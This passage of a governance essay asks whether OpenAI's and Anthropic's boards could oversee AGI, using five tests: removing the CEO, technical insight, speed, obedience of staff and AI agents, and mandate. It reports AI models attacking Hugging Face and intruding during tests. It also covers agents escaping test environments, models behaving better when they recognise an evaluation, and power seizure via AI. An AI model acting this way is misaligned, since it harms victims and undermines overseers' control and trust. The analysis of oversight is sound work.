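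A second opinion from outside would help. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, announced that four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) will evaluate alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. If they can report findings directly to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), its members will have a source that doesn't work for Altman. The directors gain much less if managers receive the findings first and pass on a summary.

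For a board to pass, someone management cannot fire should have access to the raw test results and be able to explain them to the directors. This condition extends the critic's proposals to any developer.

### Can it act in time?

If building an AI system becomes much faster than checking it, a board that waits for a finished assessment will always be judging an old system. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to stock exchanges, which halt trading when prices move past a preset level.

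A board could respond by approving standing orders. For example, if an agent got out of its test environment, the engineer on duty would have to stop all work with that model, and nobody could restart it until two directors agreed. The directors would make the difficult decision months ahead, and the engineer would only have to recognise the situation. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), which draws on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance, takes a similar approach for a project under direct government control. Its board design includes technical experts, safety cases, tripwires, pause protocols and supermajority votes.

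OpenAI's training pause of July 2026 showed that a company can stop its own work quickly once it knows about a problem, but a partial stop can shift much of the work to other models. On August 7, OpenAI restricted work on Astra because of early evidence that the model might have critical hacking skills. Over the next week, in the training runs analysed, computing power used for Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while computing power used for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop, apparently because researchers had moved to models that the new rules did not cover.

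This may have been safe, since the other models were presumably less dangerous. But such an order would have achieved very little for directors who wanted to slow the company's research as a whole. So an effective standing order has to cover what the computers may do during the pause.

Triggers that are too sensitive interrupt harmless work so often that engineers start to look for ways around them, and triggers that are too loose never fire. A board could adjust them based on how many alarms were false and how many incidents set off no alarm.

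Directors have some legal reason to prepare. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* applies Delaware's oversight duty to AI systems that improve themselves, and warns that the problem isn't confined to AI companies. A medium-sized logistics firm whose routing agent rewrites its own code overnight might give a court a clearer test case than a frontier laboratory would. The first ruling on directors' duties when a system changes faster than they can review it could therefore involve a company that doesn't develop AI.

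To pass, a board should have a preset way to stop the research without holding a meeting, and the company should have timed it in a drill. The requirement for a tested stop is published, but this standard also relies on an inference about how fast the research may move.

### Would staff and AI systems carry out its orders?

The 2023 staff revolt and the work of Davidson and colleagues both raise the question of whether a board could still direct strategy after AGI. No developer seems to have published an answer. In 2023, staff refused to accept a board's order. After AGI, such an order might go to thousands of AI agents and a few engineers who supervise them.

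A rule that AI systems must never resist shutdown does not settle who may shut them down. Rosenbacke and colleagues make this point about Anthropic, which already has such a rule in its published rules for its models. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 goes further, stating that Claude should refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks, and that the company's official decision-making processes have the final say when people disagree about safety. It does not specify what Claude should do if the board and the chief executive give opposite orders.

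A model trained to side with the board would have to judge whether a resolution was genuine and whether the directors had the authority to pass it, and a forged document might fool it. It might also learn that it can disobey whenever the company's leaders disagree. A simpler method is to put the control outside the model. A bank gives two people different keys to its vault so that it doesn't have to rely on one manager's honesty. A developer could similarly require a second approval, from someone who answers to the board, before anyone copies the weights, switches off monitoring or changes what a model is trained to value.

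A company could test this by giving agents in an isolated environment conflicting instructions from the chief executive and the board, and having outside evaluators record what happens. A bad result would be strong evidence, but a good result would be only moderate evidence because a model that recognises the exercise may behave better than it would in a real dispute.

### Does its mandate say what to do with AGI?

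A board could have all the powers described so far and still not know what it is supposed to do with them. OpenAI's mission mentions AGI, and the OpenAI Charter contains one specific instruction, a promise to help a safety-conscious rival that gets close to AGI first. The Charter gives a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger and leaves the details to case-by-case agreements. Several rivals might soon meet that standard at once, and the Charter has no rule for choosing between them. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to explain what it has done to prepare.

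Anthropic says its mission is to ensure a safe transition through transformative AI, and its trustees advise the board and leadership on the benefits and risks of advanced AI. When it announced the trust, Anthropic wrote that it did not expect trustees to intervene in its "ordinary commercial strategy". It is unclear whether that phrase would cover selling AGI to every customer, keeping it for internal research, or licensing it to one government.

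A useful mandate would name in advance a few decisions that only directors can make. These decisions might include whether to let AI systems do research without human review, who may use the strongest model before release, and whether to hand control to a public authority. This list is an inference, and others could reasonably add to it.

The mandate would also have to limit the directors. *AI 2027* warns that the small committee in charge of the project could use its AI systems to take power permanently. A real board would be in a similar position if it could dismiss the chief executive, understand the research, act quickly and command the AI systems. As a board grows stronger, it matters more who can remove its members. OpenAI writes that AGI "must be democratically governed", but nobody outside the Foundation elects its directors, and nobody outside the trust elects Anthropic's trustees.

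### Who declares that OpenAI has built AGI

For several years, a clause in OpenAI's dealings with Microsoft left OpenAI's nonprofit board to determine when the company had built AGI, defined as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". Microsoft's licence would not cover such a system. VentureBeat's *OpenAI's six member board will decide when we've attained AGI* described the arrangement in November 2023, days before the board dismissed Altman. Anthony Casey, a law professor at the University of Chicago, called it "unusual" for a board to decide something so operational, but saw no legal obstacle.

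Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, followed the clause through later announcements and press reports.

| Date | Who decides | What follows for Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Not stated in the announcement | It commercialises some "pre-AGI" technology |
| November 2023 | OpenAI's nonprofit board | Its licence excludes AGI |
| December 2024, reporting on a 2023 agreement | AGI requires systems able to earn the maximum profits due to early investors, about $100 billion | Not reported |
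| October 2025 | OpenAI declares AGI, and an independent expert panel verifies it | It keeps rights to models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI |
| February 2026 | The companies describe the definition and process as unchanged | No change |
| April 2026 | The announcement mentions neither AGI nor the panel | It keeps a non-exclusive licence through 2032 |

The profit test that The Information reported in December 2024 made the board's role much narrower than it had seemed. Under that test, a system that outperformed people at nearly everything would not count as AGI until it could earn enough money.

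Under the 2025 agreement, a declaration verified by the panel would end OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft (OpenAI, 2025). It would also end Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise run through 2030. OpenAI did not say in the announcement who would sit on the panel or who would choose them.

Under the amended agreement OpenAI (2026) announced in April, revenue payments continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a cap. Willison concludes from that phrase that the AGI clause is no longer in effect, and The Verge reached the same conclusion. The companies did not say this, and the full contract is not public, so some part of the old process may survive.

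If Willison is right, the board has lost leverage. In 2023 it could in principle have denied Microsoft, the company's largest investor, access to AGI with a single vote. 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, an interview with Tyler Whitmer of Not For Private Gain, counts this loss among the main concessions of the restructuring, because Microsoft can now sell products based on AGI.

The change also helps directors. Before it, a declaration of AGI would have cost Microsoft a large sum, so any honest statement about AGI risked a legal fight, and OpenAI had a financial reason to declare it early. In September 2026, OpenAI could announce an "AGI era" without obviously triggering these consequences. Directors are now free to treat AGI as a safety question, but nothing in the announced terms requires them to address it.

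### How OpenAI and Anthropic do on the five tests

The grades below are based on public evidence up to early December 2026. "Unknown" means the company may have what it needs, but outsiders can't tell.

| Test | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Can the board remove the chief executive? | **Unknown.** It has the legal power. The 2023 dismissal failed, but under an older structure | **Unknown.** If the founders' three directors refused, all four of the trust's would have to agree. Nobody has tried |
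| Can it understand the research without relying on management? | **Unknown.** Two SSC members are AI researchers and outside assessors have started work, but Not For Private Gain found no sign of staff for the committee | **Fail.** The trust's directors come from other fields, and there is no public sign that they or the trustees have their own technical staff |
| Can it act in time? | **Fail.** The company took a week to realise that its models had attacked Hugging Face. It has since tightened its rules | **Fail.** Rosenbacke and colleagues note that it found four intrusions by its models only when it searched about 141,000 old test transcripts |
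| Would staff and AI systems carry out its orders? | **Unknown.** Staff refused in 2023, and no public exercise covers AI agents | **Unknown.** Claude's constitution favours official decisions, but no public exercise sets the board against the chief executive |
| Does its mandate say what to do with AGI? | **Pass,** narrowly. The Charter has an instruction for one situation | **Fail.** The published mission sets a goal but gives no instruction |

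Two of these grades are debatable. OpenAI's only pass depends on a promise in a 2018 document, and a stricter grader would want to know whether the directors still intend to keep it. Anthropic failed on timing, but its incidents were smaller than OpenAI's, and it looked for them without a victim first reporting an attack, though only after OpenAI's disclosure.

Several of the unknowns would be easy to resolve. Either company could rehearse a change of chief executive, or run the conflicting-orders exercise, and publish the result without revealing how its models work. Anthropic fails on technical knowledge now, but could probably pass by hiring one or two people for the trust.

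### If one company acts alone, or governments act first

One objection is that these tests apply to a single company, while the danger comes from several companies racing. A board that passes all five could halt its own laboratory, and a less careful rival could still build AGI a few months later. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that each company can slow itself but "none can slow the others". OpenAI's leaders seem to agree. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Greg Brockman want developers to jointly set a ceiling for superintelligence and to have new safeguards ready each time they raise it.

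This is a good reason not to rely on boards alone. Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's SSC, thinks that reducing the risk to an acceptable level would take domestic and international coordination. But he also thinks developers can do a lot on their own by slowing down when necessary and sharing evidence about risks. An agreement between laboratories works only if somebody at each one can make that laboratory stop. If a chief executive promised a limit and then ignored it, rivals would need that company's board to be able to enforce the promise. Most of the tests are therefore useful for coordination too, and a company can pass all of them without slowing down.

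Another objection is that governments would take over before a board faced any of this. Tallarita thinks only governments are in a position to regulate such risks, according to Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023). *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* suggests that governments could oversee data centres running automated AI research more closely, develop ways to pause particular workloads, and hold war games to practise for a sudden acceleration. It also warns officials to consider how such powers could be abused.

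Officials may not move in time, since the delays in the table apply to them as much as to directors, and they start with less information. A government could also take direct control, though experts disagree about how likely that is. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, which considers this scenario, cautions that a careless project could harm national security more than the present arrangement does.

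Even then, some group would have to do what the board does now, as the Oversight Committee does in *AI 2027*. The same five questions would apply to that group, with a president or minister in place of the chief executive. The group would also have to find out quickly whose orders the company's AI systems were already following.
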